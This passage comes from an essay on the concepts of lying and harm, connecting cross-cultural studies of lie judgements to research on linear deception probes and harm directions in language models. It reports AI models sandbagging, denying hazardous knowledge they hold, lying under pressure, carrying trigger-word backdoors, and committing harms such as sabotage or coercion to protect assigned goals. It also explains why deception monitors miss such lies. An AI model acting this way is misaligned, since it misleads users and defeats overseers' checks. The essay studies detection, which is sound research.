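| A man with football tickets calls in sick and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

All 19 comparisons come out as Coleman and Kay would predict, but the weights are different. On average, stories with falsity score 3.1 points higher than stories without it, and the differences for intent and belief are 1.4 and 0.7. Adding these amounts for each element a story has to a base of 1.3 gives a total within about 0.75 points of every score in the table. Indonesian judgements of lying are therefore close to a weighted sum of properties, with most of the weight on falsity, which mattered least to English speakers. The nurse who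 made an honest mistake scored 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 among American, Arabic and Hungarian speakers.

The experiment has weaknesses. Adha followed Coleman and Kay in excluding anyone who misjudged the cake or chess story, which guarantees some of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because each combination has only one story, that story's details can be mistaken for the effect of an element. For example, one participant called the nurse a liar partly because her mistake could have been fatal. It is also debatable whether the man with the football tickets had "no intent to deceive", since he told his boss something he thought was untrue.

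In further replications for Adha (2023), *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, Mandarin speakers put falsity first, as Indonesian speakers did, while Hungarian and Russian speakers put belief first. Translation may explain some of this difference. Adha cites Sakaba's argument that the Japanese word *uso*, usually translated as "lie", can mean little more than "that's not true" and doesn't have to be an accusation. Whatever the cause, a lie probe trained on labels from annotators in Jakarta would differ from one trained on labels from annotators in Chicago.

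### Definitions and hard cases

A philosopher can accept all these scores and still think that lying has an exact definition. "Odd number" has one, even though people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. Adha lists four conditions for lying that the philosopher Mahon drew from the literature: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone, and intends that person to believe it. By this definition, only two of the eight stories, the cake and the faked illness, contain a lie.

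Some philosophers want to drop the intent to deceive from the definition of lying because bald-faced lies fool nobody. Krstic (2021) describes a gambler whose wife catches him with that afternoon's betting tickets and who still denies gambling. He can hardly expect her to believe him. Defenders of the condition reply that he may hope to make her slightly less certain, or that he isn't really asserting anything and so isn't lying.

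Others want to add the condition that the statement must be false. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, point out that someone accused of lying can apparently clear their name by showing that what they said was true. In one of their scenarios, Samantha thinks that Allen is on an extra coffee break and covers for him by telling the boss that he is meeting a client. Across scenarios of this kind, 90% of judgements were that the speaker had lied when the statement was false, compared with 59% when it happened to be true. The figures were almost the same, 94% and 58%, when people had at least thirty seconds to think and were warned that they might have to justify their answer.

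The answer options made a bigger difference. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants could choose between "tried to lie and did lie" and "tried to lie but didn't lie", and only 10% said that a speaker had lied when the statement turned out to be true. Turri and Turri think people are tempted to answer "yes" to a plain yes-or-no question to blame the speaker. Wiegmann and two colleagues object that the longer options are unnatural and make people consider whether the statement is true when they otherwise wouldn't. When researchers collect labels for a probe, their choice of answer options can change the majority label for a borderline case.

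Turri and Turri tentatively favour a prototype concept in which falsity is central but not required, as flight is for birds. They also leave open that people have several concepts of lying. Neither a definition nor a prototype deals comfortably with all of the following:

- Misleading truths. The woman with the ex-boyfriend does what Sally did to Kevin, and Indonesian speakers scored her close to "can't say". When a boy mentions only one of his three homework assignments so that his mother will let him go out, 78% of participants in another experiment that Adha describes said that he lied.
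- White lies. The party guest says something false and knows it, but doesn't expect his hostess to believe it.
- Bluffs. A poker player who raises on a weak hand misleads the table without stating anything, and everyone agreed to this by sitting down.
- Fiction. An actor says false things all evening without deceiving anybody.

Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, traces the meaning of "lie" to people's everyday models of how we exchange information. This may explain why fiction and politeness are awkward cases. Informing someone isn't the point of either, so the usual expectations about truth are suspended. A detector that ignores the setting will struggle to distinguish fiction from deception.

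### One deception probe or several

The setting in which researchers collect training data for deception probes is a problem from the start, because they often ask the model to pretend. They give it one of two system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), such as "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person". In both cases they start the model's reply with the same words, such as "The blue whale is the...". A linear probe is then trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Since the reply stops before it becomes true or false, the probe can't rely on whether the reply is true.

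Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes to see which choices affect their performance. On Gemma 2 (9B), the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 (70B), the wording explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The honest and deceptive examples differ only in the instruction, so rewording it changes everything the probe has to learn from, whether that is intent, tone or willingness to play a part.

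Natarajan and colleagues also wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment, forgery and partial truths. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. The baseline, which used the generic instructions quoted above, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small sample from three of the datasets and then tested on other examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best type-specific probe for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

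| Dataset | Baseline | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game: the model is told outright to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sandbagging: the model deliberately underperforms on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts: the model is under pressure to lie | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The baseline probe scored 0.374 on MASK, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, as Natarajan and colleagues suspect. In one example, the model played a spokesperson who had to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

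### Choosing the best probe afterwards

The 0.797 figure is too optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner using the same results they reported. Suppose 16 probes are equally good, each with a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance variation in the test examples gives each measured score an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 scores will then average about 0.75. Reporting only the winner would show a gain of 0.05 even though no probe is better than any other. Real probes tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

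Natarajan and colleagues call the figure a ceiling and ran two checks on it. In one, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half, and looked at how it ranked on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so luck alone doesn't explain the results. But both halves of a dataset have the same quirks. If all the lies in a dataset come from corporate spokespeople, a probe that reacts to corporate language will rank first on both halves.

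In the other check, the right probe for each dataset was known in advance. The researchers had a model write a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, using instructions worded differently from the training ones. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is evidence that the probes are partly specialised. It doesn't show that a deployed monitor could gain the full 0.108, because the monitor would have to identify the type of deception in a real conversation, which this check didn't test. Many of the probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that several types share a signal.

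The probes' scores on all the test examples also fell into groups:

| Types in the group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure to be dishonest | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | alone |

Seven control probes, for behaviour such as joking and role-play, formed a separate group. So there seem to be more than one but fewer than 16 kinds of deception signal. The groups don't follow any obvious human classification. The white-lie probe is in the same group as the forgery probe, not the overt-lie probe. The evasion and partial-truth probes are in different groups, even though Sally's answer to Kevin was both. The grouping comes from one layer of one model and one set of instructions, so another researcher's wording could well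 produce different groups.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A stricter test of a lie detector uses lies and honest answers that are word-for-word identical. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Geometry of Lies* using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies produced by four language models. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, so Sally did not lie by this definition. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

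In the hardest of the benchmark's seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a question about something hazardous, although tests have shown that it does know. On Llama 3.3's lies, the benchmark's own probe has an AUROC of 0.12, while a probe trained in the same way at a deeper layer reaches 0.936. But checking whether the model says "I don't know" does almost as well, with 0.916, because nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge and most of the honest replies aren't. At the benchmark's alarm threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies, the deeper probe detects none of the 139 lies.

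Al Zami and colleagues built two directions without using any labelled lies:

1. The persona direction. A model plays deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The direction is the average activation for the deceptive roles minus the average for the honest ones. To an existing set of roles they added ten about knowledge, including a "feigned novice" who knows the answer and claims not to.
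2. The knowledge direction. The model sees 60 questions it can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places, and "replies" to all of them with the same scripted denial. The direction is the difference between the two averages, so the words of the reply can't contribute to it.

The persona direction did well at first. On Llama 3.3, its mean AUROC across different kinds of lie was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Adding the direction to the model's activations also reduced the rate at which the model revealed an awkward fact from 48% to 20%, while random directions had no such effect. However, the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles.

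Then came the test with identical words. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." For comparison, the researchers scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the top 2.5% of these reached 0.733 or more. (Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so any direction that happens to separate the topics will partly separate the lies.)

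| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Needed to beat random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction falls short on Llama and Qwen and only just passes on the other two models. A version built from the new roles alone shows why, because on Llama it detected denials of knowledge, whether or not they were honest. It flagged 88% of the lies in the hazardous-knowledge dataset and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

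It also did worse than ordinary probes across different kinds of lie on Qwen, even after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character far more often. On Llama, excluding the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the direction that transferred best came from contrasting flatterers with blunt critics, with no deceptive roles. That direction helps to detect lies, but it would be strange to call it the model's concept of deception.

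The knowledge direction does better on identical words, except on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available, but it has other problems. A simple text classifier can tell answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, so the direction may reflect the kind of question and not what the model knows. A supervised probe did about as well on Llama's identical replies. The researchers also tested the direction on models that others had trained to know a user's gender and deny it. It narrowly beat random directions on Llama's version (0.861 against 0.824) but scored only 0.440 on Mistral's. On Gemma, it ranked honest answers above lies when the model had simply been told to deceive.

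Al Zami and colleagues also added the two directions' scores, but on average for Llama, the sum was no better than the persona direction alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, all six of their detectors missed more than half the lies on every model.

### The case for a shared signal

Other results from 2026 give much more support to a common deception direction. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether a probe trained on one family of models could detect lies in another. Activations from different models have different numbers of entries and no common axes, so they can't be compared directly. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through every model and measured the cosine similarity between each new activation and that model's activations on the 48 prompts. This turns an activation from any model into a list of 48 numbers.

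Lie-detection probes trained on one small model and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.933 across three models from different families. The mean was still 0.821 when the prompt also changed, from a role-play to a bluffing game in which the model made up its own falsehood. In one of the models, a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0.

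The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length. The results across languages held, as did transfer between two of the model families, but with the third, Phi-3, one score dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0. A score near 0 means that the probe still separates the two groups almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. In that case the probe must have been relying on something other than deception, though the padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3.

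These test lies are much easier than those in Liars' Bench. Nyoma instructed models to lie, and they gave false answers to simple questions, such as the capital of a country. One of the two prompts begins by proposing a fiction game, and an actor who follows such a script isn't deceiving anyone. The lies also differ from the honest answers in their wording and instructions. Liars' Bench includes some instructed lies too, and detectors generally do well on those. In its difficult cases, a lie and an honest reply can look the same and differ only in the model's knowledge.

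Nyoma tried to isolate the effect of having learned the right answers in another experiment, which compared two versions of GPT-2. One had learned to give right answers normally and wrong answers after a trigger word. The other had learned only the wrong answers. When both gave wrong answers, the first version's activations were more than twice as spread out across directions as the second's. If the versions differed only in whether they had learned the right answers, this extra spread would be a sign of lying rather than error. But only the first version's prompts contained the trigger word, and a longer or stranger prompt could also spread out the activations.

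In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue more carefully for common ground. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 (8B) and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging. They found the activations' principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, kept the top 100, and searched these for a small set that would make the probe transfer well.

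| | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Probe on components that a language model judged general | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Probe on components chosen using the target's labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The search in the last row needed only about 15 components. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to detect quite different kinds of deception, but the ordinary probe had weighted the wrong components. Because the search used labels from the target dataset, its results show what is possible, not what a monitor would achieve on a new kind of deception. For the middle row, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. This method used no target labels and closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for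 sandbagging.

The searches selected only five components for more than one target dataset. The role-play data may therefore contain several partly separate signals, some useful for insider trading and others for sandbagging. We would expect this if deception were a bundle of properties, each with its own direction.

### Why do the probes transfer poorly?

One explanation for a probe's poor transfer is that deception is a cluster concept. This works only if the model represents kinds of deception separately or the probe's training examples leave out some of the properties, because otherwise a weighted sum of properties can cover every member of the cluster. A second explanation is that the probe learned to detect accidental cues, such as role-play, long prompts or the phrase "I don't know". A third is that the labels are wrong about what the model believes. A lie involves a mismatch between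 assertion and belief, so a researcher who mistakes a model's ignorance for concealment will label an honest error as a lie.

The explanations make different predictions:

| If the cause is... | Match the wording of lies and honest answers | Verify what the model believes | Train on many kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate representations for each kind | Transfer stays poor | Transfer stays poor | Helps only with the kinds included |
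| Accidental cues | The old probe fails, and one trained on matched examples transfers better | Little change | Helps with new kinds too, if the cues vary |
| Wrong labels | Little change | Transfer improves | Little help if the new labels have the same errors |

A cue whose relationship to lying is reversed in the new dataset is a more natural explanation for the AUROCs of 0.12 on denied knowledge and 0.374 on MASK than wrong labels or separate representations. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.95, but 40% of the examples labelled as lies are honest mistakes that score like any other honest answer. Its measured AUROC will be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Even if every example labelled as a lie were an honest mistake, the AUROC would only fall to 0.5. Separate representations at right angles would also give about 0.5.

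The tests with identical words also point to accidental cues, because most of the persona direction's apparent success on denied knowledge disappeared in them. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Cooney and colleagues, who found that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying, which is a serious problem with the labels. But when Cooney and colleagues built models whose beliefs they had checked, detectors that read activations did much worse on them. Bad labels may therefore have raised the detectors' scores rather than lowered them.

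Results from mixed training data count against fully separate representations. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on every dataset except the one they tested it on. Excluding denied knowledge, the mean AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.758 for probes trained on a single dataset. Training on several kinds of lies therefore helped the probe detect a kind it had never seen. Denied knowledge was the exception, and it may be a separate case because it involves concealing knowledge, not just saying something false.

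Accidental cues are the best-supported explanation so far, so most of these failures provide little evidence about whether deception is a cluster inside a model. A version of Coleman and Kay's experiment could test that more directly. A researcher would first find out what a model believes by asking it many questions repeatedly, when it has no reason to lie, and keep the questions it consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. On the questions it gets wrong, a sincere answer is an honest mistake, and an attempted lie may happen to be true. Asking both kinds of question in situations where the model does or doesn't have a reason to mislead would give all eight combinations, and the same sentence could serve as the reply in each.

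With many examples of each combination, instead of the original single example, the researcher could train a probe on some combinations and test it on the others. If the model adds up the elements, the probe's scores on new combinations should rise with the number and weight of the elements present. If the model has separate representations, the probe should score near chance on combinations unlike those in its training data. The model's judgements of the same examples would show whether it weights falsity, belief and intent more like an English speaker or an Indonesian speaker.

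## Harm

Harm varies in amount much more obviously than lying does. A death, for example, is a far greater harm than a bruise. Harms also differ in kind. Injury, theft, humiliation and a lost opportunity have little in common. Amount and kind can vary separately, so stealing five dollars and stealing someone's life savings are the same kind of harm in very different amounts.

As with lies, how serious a harm is doesn't always match how clearly it counts as one. A bruise is minor but plainly a harm. Missing out on a promotion because the manager had second thoughts may leave someone much worse off than a bruise would, yet people can reasonably doubt that it is a harm.

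### Worse off than what?

Philosophers have mostly tried to define harm in terms of welfare, or how well someone's life is going. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) discusses three main accounts and a hard case for each.

| Account | Someone suffers a harm if... | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | an event leaves them worse off than they would have been without it | Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al hadn't |
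| Temporal | they are worse off than before | Someone born with a painful condition has never been better off |
| Non-comparative | they are badly off | A drug lowers a brilliant professor's IQ by a few points, and she is still very clever |

In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) gives a precise version of the counterfactual account, on which an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. If Al breaks Tim's nose, but somebody else breaks it in the closest world where Al leaves him alone, the account implies that Al did Tim no harm.

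Unruh argues that the counterfactual account is about a different concept. Tim is plainly in a harmed state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Whether Al harmed him is a question about Al's responsibility, and the answer may depend on what would have happened if Al had acted differently. Researchers who look for a harm feature face the same ambiguity. A probe learns to detect a
harmed state or a harmful act depending on whether it is trained on descriptions of victims or of wrongdoers. Safety datasets often label requests that a model shouldn't help with instead, and these may never harm anyone.

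Unruh proposes that someone suffers a harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it was before. This account gives the intuitive answer in all three hard cases, but it may seem to put two different things under one name. Unruh replies that both adversely affect a person's welfare.

Even with exact numbers for welfare, a threshold on a single weighted sum of "before" and "now" couldn't apply this definition. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the professor, who goes from 10 to 9, suffers a harm because she has lost well-being. A patient whose pain eases from −10 to −1 is still in a harmed state, because −1 is bad. Averaging these two cases gives someone who goes from 0 to 4, and that person suffers no harm. But any such threshold that includes the first two people must also include the third. As with the mismatch between assertion and belief, a model would have to compute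 something further before one direction could represent the result.

In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley made a more drastic proposal, that moral philosophers stop relying on the concept of harm altogether. According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2017), Bradley considered the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. In his view, it gives the wrong answer in cases like Tim's. It also wrongly counts it as a harm when Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs but tries them out and keeps them, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. Abandoning the concept would be a large change, since many moral principles, such as the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, are stated in terms of harm.

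Bradley also required a theory to explain what all harms have in common. If harm is a cluster concept, there may be no informative answer, and we should expect repeated failures to define it. But these failures don't prove that harm is a cluster concept, because the right definition may not have been found yet. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) rejected several existing accounts and proposed another.

### An agent, a patient and the damage between them

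One psychological theory of what people perceive as harm closely resembles a theory of thematic roles. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people judge right and wrong using a template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, built on this template to define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. They hold that harm in this sense is a continuum and depends on what people perceive, not on objective facts.

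Schein and Gray's opening example is "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man without knowing what gishing is, much as Kako's participants inferred what a rom does when it mecks a zarg. But Schein and Gray state that the man acted intentionally and that the girl cried, so readers only have to infer that his act made her cry.

The elements of dyadic harm match some of Dowty's properties but not others:

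| Dowty's property | Counterpart in dyadic harm | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts by choice | The agent's intention | Yes |
| Agent is sentient | The patient's capacity to feel | No, the sides are reversed |
| Agent causes an event or change | The agent causes damage | Yes |
| Agent moves | None | No |
| Agent exists independently | None | No |
| Patient changes state | Damage | Partly, because damage is a change for the worse |
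| Patient undergoes another's causal effect | The agent's act damages the patient | Yes |
| Patient is an incremental theme | None | No |
| Patient stays still | None | No |
| Patient doesn't exist independently | None | No, since a victim usually exists before the harm |

The patient's vulnerability has no counterpart on Dowty's lists. The two accounts also differ over sentience. Schein and Gray divide the mind into agency (thinking and doing) and experience (feeling). People see much agency and little experience in Google, and the reverse in puppies. A company that knowingly sells a dangerous toy can therefore be a very good example of a moral agent without feeling anything. Dowty always treats sentience as an agent property, so an injured child has an agent property that the company lacks. If a language model reused its representation of grammatical agents to represent wrongdoers, the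 child's suffering would make the child look more like the wrongdoer.

The elements also combine differently. Schein and Gray write that moral judgement is proportional to the agent's agency, the patient's experience and the clarity of the causal link. Taken literally, this means multiplying the three. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. An earthquake that injures a child scores 0 for agency and 1 for the other two. The sum is 2 out of a possible 3, but the product is 0, which fits the fact that nobody did anything wrong. A toddler who squashes an ant might score 0.2 for agency, 0.1 for the ant's experience and 1 for the causal link, which gives a sum of 1.3 and a product of 0.02.

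Harm would be a cluster concept if its elements were added together, because no single element would be necessary. Multiplying them would make every element necessary, though each could be present to a small degree, so harm would be graded without being a cluster concept. Schein and Gray compare their template to Wittgenstein's account of games, which fits addition better, but their examples of weak harms fit multiplication.

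Response times give some evidence for the continuum. In a 2015 experiment that Schein and Gray describe, people quickly judged whether acts were harmful. They took about 600 milliseconds for murder, 700 for adultery, 800 for lying and 850 for gossip. Judgements of immorality followed the same order, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for how negative each act seemed in general.

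These response times measure how easily people classify an act, not how much harm it does. People may hesitate to call lying harmful because many lies are harmless. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern for odd numbers, even though no odd number is odder than another.

Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, objected that the 2012 version of the theory may be too simple to explain several findings about moral judgement. One difficulty is that people condemn negligence and recklessness. They condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, for example, although the driver intended no damage and caused none. Schein and Gray reply that people respond to the harm they imagine could have happened. This reply accounts for the lack of damage better than the lack of intention. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any act could have hurt someone.

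A related dispute concerns stories that researchers wrote to be harmless, such as one about a secret, consensual relationship between siblings. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that people condemned the siblings but struggled to say why. Schein and Gray answer that participants never accepted that the relationship was harmless. In an earlier study, 59% of adults identified a victim, and in a 2015 replication participants didn't believe the relationship would be free of bad consequences. But Schein and Gray also hold that condemning an act makes it seem more harmful. The participants may therefore have condemned the siblings first and found a victim afterwards.

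If the theory is even partly right, two people who label the same request differently may agree about what "harm" means but disagree about whether a turkey, a fetus or a nation can be a victim.

### Fifty-five probes and one direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the subconcept-probing study mentioned earlier, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found that probes for different kinds of harm lie close to a single line. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 (8B) for each of 55 subcategories of harmful request, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. For each probe, they used ten prompts from the subcategory and ten ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The weights of each probe give one direction.

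To measure how many dimensions the 55 directions need, Shah and colleagues computed their effective rank. The calculation finds a set of axes at right angles to each other, starting with the one along which the weight vectors extend furthest overall. If σₖ² is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths along axis *k*, and *n* is the number of axes, the effective rank is

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

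The effective rank *K* is the smallest number of axes that together hold at least a share *τ* of the total. Suppose *τ* is 0.95 and two probes have weights (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first axis holds 25 + 25 = 50 and the second holds 1 + 1 = 2, so the first has 50/52, or 96%, of the total, and the effective rank is 1. With weights of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the first axis holds only 80%, so the effective rank is 2.

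The 55 probes are nearly the same in Llama. In nearly every layer, their effective rank was 1 at *τ* = 0.95. If all the weight vectors have the same length, a typical probe has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the common axis. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 2 (7B), where the rank fell to 1 only at lower values of *τ*.

A low rank doesn't rule out separate directions for separate kinds of harm. Suppose that prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm differ from the Alpaca prompts by 5 units along a shared direction and by 1 unit along a direction of their own, with all 56 directions at right angles. If each probe's weights equal this difference, the first axis accounts for 96% of the total, so the effective rank is 1. If we then subtract the shared part, reaching 95% takes 53 axes.

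The shared direction could stand for anything that distinguishes the 55 sets of prompts from Alpaca, so a low rank does not show that it stands for harm. One of the subcategories is tax planning, which the dataset includes under tailored financial advice. Tax planning and racial hate are more likely to have in common that some policy restricts such requests than that both are harmful. The probes' average accuracy also fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on new datasets. "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" were among the highest-scoring words for weapons and were also near the top for data theft.

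Researchers can make the comparison stricter by choosing harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. This choice matters even for a general harm probe. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them in other languages. When the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, the probes performed worse in languages with less available text. Easier comparisons did not reveal this weakness.

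Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as filing a tax refund with a stolen ID and filing one's own. They then separated a harm component shared by 11 categories from the remainder in each category. Some remainders still carried harmfulness, especially those for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, while others seemed to carry little beyond the topic. Ranked by this remaining harmfulness, the categories came in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. These models therefore seem to have both a common harm signal and further signals for some kinds of harm.

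*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the harm signal lies mostly along one direction, whereas Shah and colleagues could still train accurate probes after removing the first directions they found. But even a concentrated signal doesn't determine a unique direction. In the 2026 paper, the harm direction and a refusal direction pointed different ways, yet each had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when tested under the conditions used to find the other.

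### Kinds of harmful reasoning

A different comparison can make directions look almost unrelated. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,018 pieces of written reasoning, most from models that went along with a harmful request. Human annotators labelled a small sample of sentences, and Claude labelled all 56,931, giving each one of 16 roles. Some roles contribute to the harm, such as supplying dangerous knowledge or suggesting how to conceal something. Others resist it, such as pointing out a risk, and a few are neutral.

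Kakkar and colleagues computed a direction for each role and found that several pairs were nearly at right angles, including supplying knowledge and concealment, although both serve a harmful goal. They conclude that the models represent both that they are being harmful and how.

These are roles in a line of reasoning, not kinds of injury. Concealment, for example, can be part of a plan for a theft or a poisoning. Right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

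The choice of comparison matters here too. In the example with 55 kinds of harm, any two of the differences from Alpaca have a cosine similarity of 0.96. If we instead compare each kind with the average of the other 54, the shared part cancels and the similarity drops to −0.02. Two research teams could therefore study the same activations and report either a single harm direction or 55 unrelated ones, each correct for the comparison it used.

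Detecting the roles was much harder than detecting harm in general. Linear probes had an F1 above 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 labels. The correct role was still among the probes' top five guesses about 97% of the time, so they picked up much of the relevant information. The probes also scored each sentence separately, and some sentences are ambiguous out of context. For example, "This activity is illegal" can be a real warning if a refusal follows and an empty disclaimer if it doesn't.

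The harm signal may also appear at different layers for different kinds of harmful prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found one harm direction for each layer and followed each prompt's score through the model. The score typically passed a threshold at around layer 7 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and at around layer 19 for social stereotypes. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could wrongly conclude that the model has no harm signal for stereotypes.

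### One scale for every harm

None of these studies measured how severe a harm was, but Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) did in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They wrote 18 harmful acts, with a mild, a moderate and a severe version of each of six kinds: leaking information, deception, impersonation, sabotage, coercion and withholding help. They added four outcomes for reference, from a ten-minute wait to a hundred deaths, and asked Qwen 2.5 (32B) which harm in each pair was more severe.

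They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each harm *j* a position *v*ⱼ on a single scale:

$$P(j \text{ judged more severe than } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_j - v_k)}}$$

If two harms have the same position, the model should choose each of them half the time. It should choose the more severe harm 73% of the time if they are one unit apart, and 95% of the time if they are three units apart.

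The fitted order agreed with the model's preference in 98% of pairs, and the exceptions were mostly close calls. The model had to choose in every case, but it could have rated a leak worse than a threat, the threat worse than an impersonation, and the impersonation worse than the leak, and no single scale can fit all three of those choices.

Jaipersaud and Creager also asked whether the model would commit each of the 18 harms to protect each of 14 goals, such as meeting a deadline. The severity of the harm and the importance of the goal together explained 56% of the variation in the model's answers for combinations left out of the fitting. Adding the kind of harm raised this to only 59%, while giving each goal and each harm its own effect raised it to 81%. Individual harms therefore differ in ways that the severity scale doesn't capture, and the kind of harm accounts for little of that difference.

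Which of the six kinds a harm belongs to may matter so little partly because the severe versions resemble each other. The worst cases of four kinds involve physical danger: the worst deception is a false evacuation order, the worst impersonation sends people into an unsafe building, the worst sabotage disables a hospital's patient monitors, and the worst case of withholding help leaves someone to die. Apart from threats to ruin someone's career, the list has no severe theft or humiliation that leaves everyone physically safe.

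### Are severity and kind separate?

A single scale in a model's answers doesn't show that there is a single severity direction in its activations. A model has to reduce everything it represents about two harms to one choice, and it could do that in more than one way. Let *s* be severity, **v** a general severity direction and **u**ₖ the direction for harms of kind *k*, all at right angles. Two possible arrangements are

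$$\mathbf{x} = s\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{x} = s\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

In the first, severity and kind are separate. In the second, severity is the distance along a direction that belongs to the kind, so there is no general severity direction. A probe that adds up all the kind directions would still recover *s* perfectly. The two arrangements therefore give the same result when a researcher trains a severity probe on every kind of harm, and different results in other tests:

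| Test | Severity has its own direction | Severity is distance along each kind's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Train a severity probe on all kinds | Works | Works |
| Train it on injuries and test it on thefts | Works | Every theft scores 0 |
| Identify the kind of a very mild harm | As easy as for a severe harm | Harder than for a severe harm |

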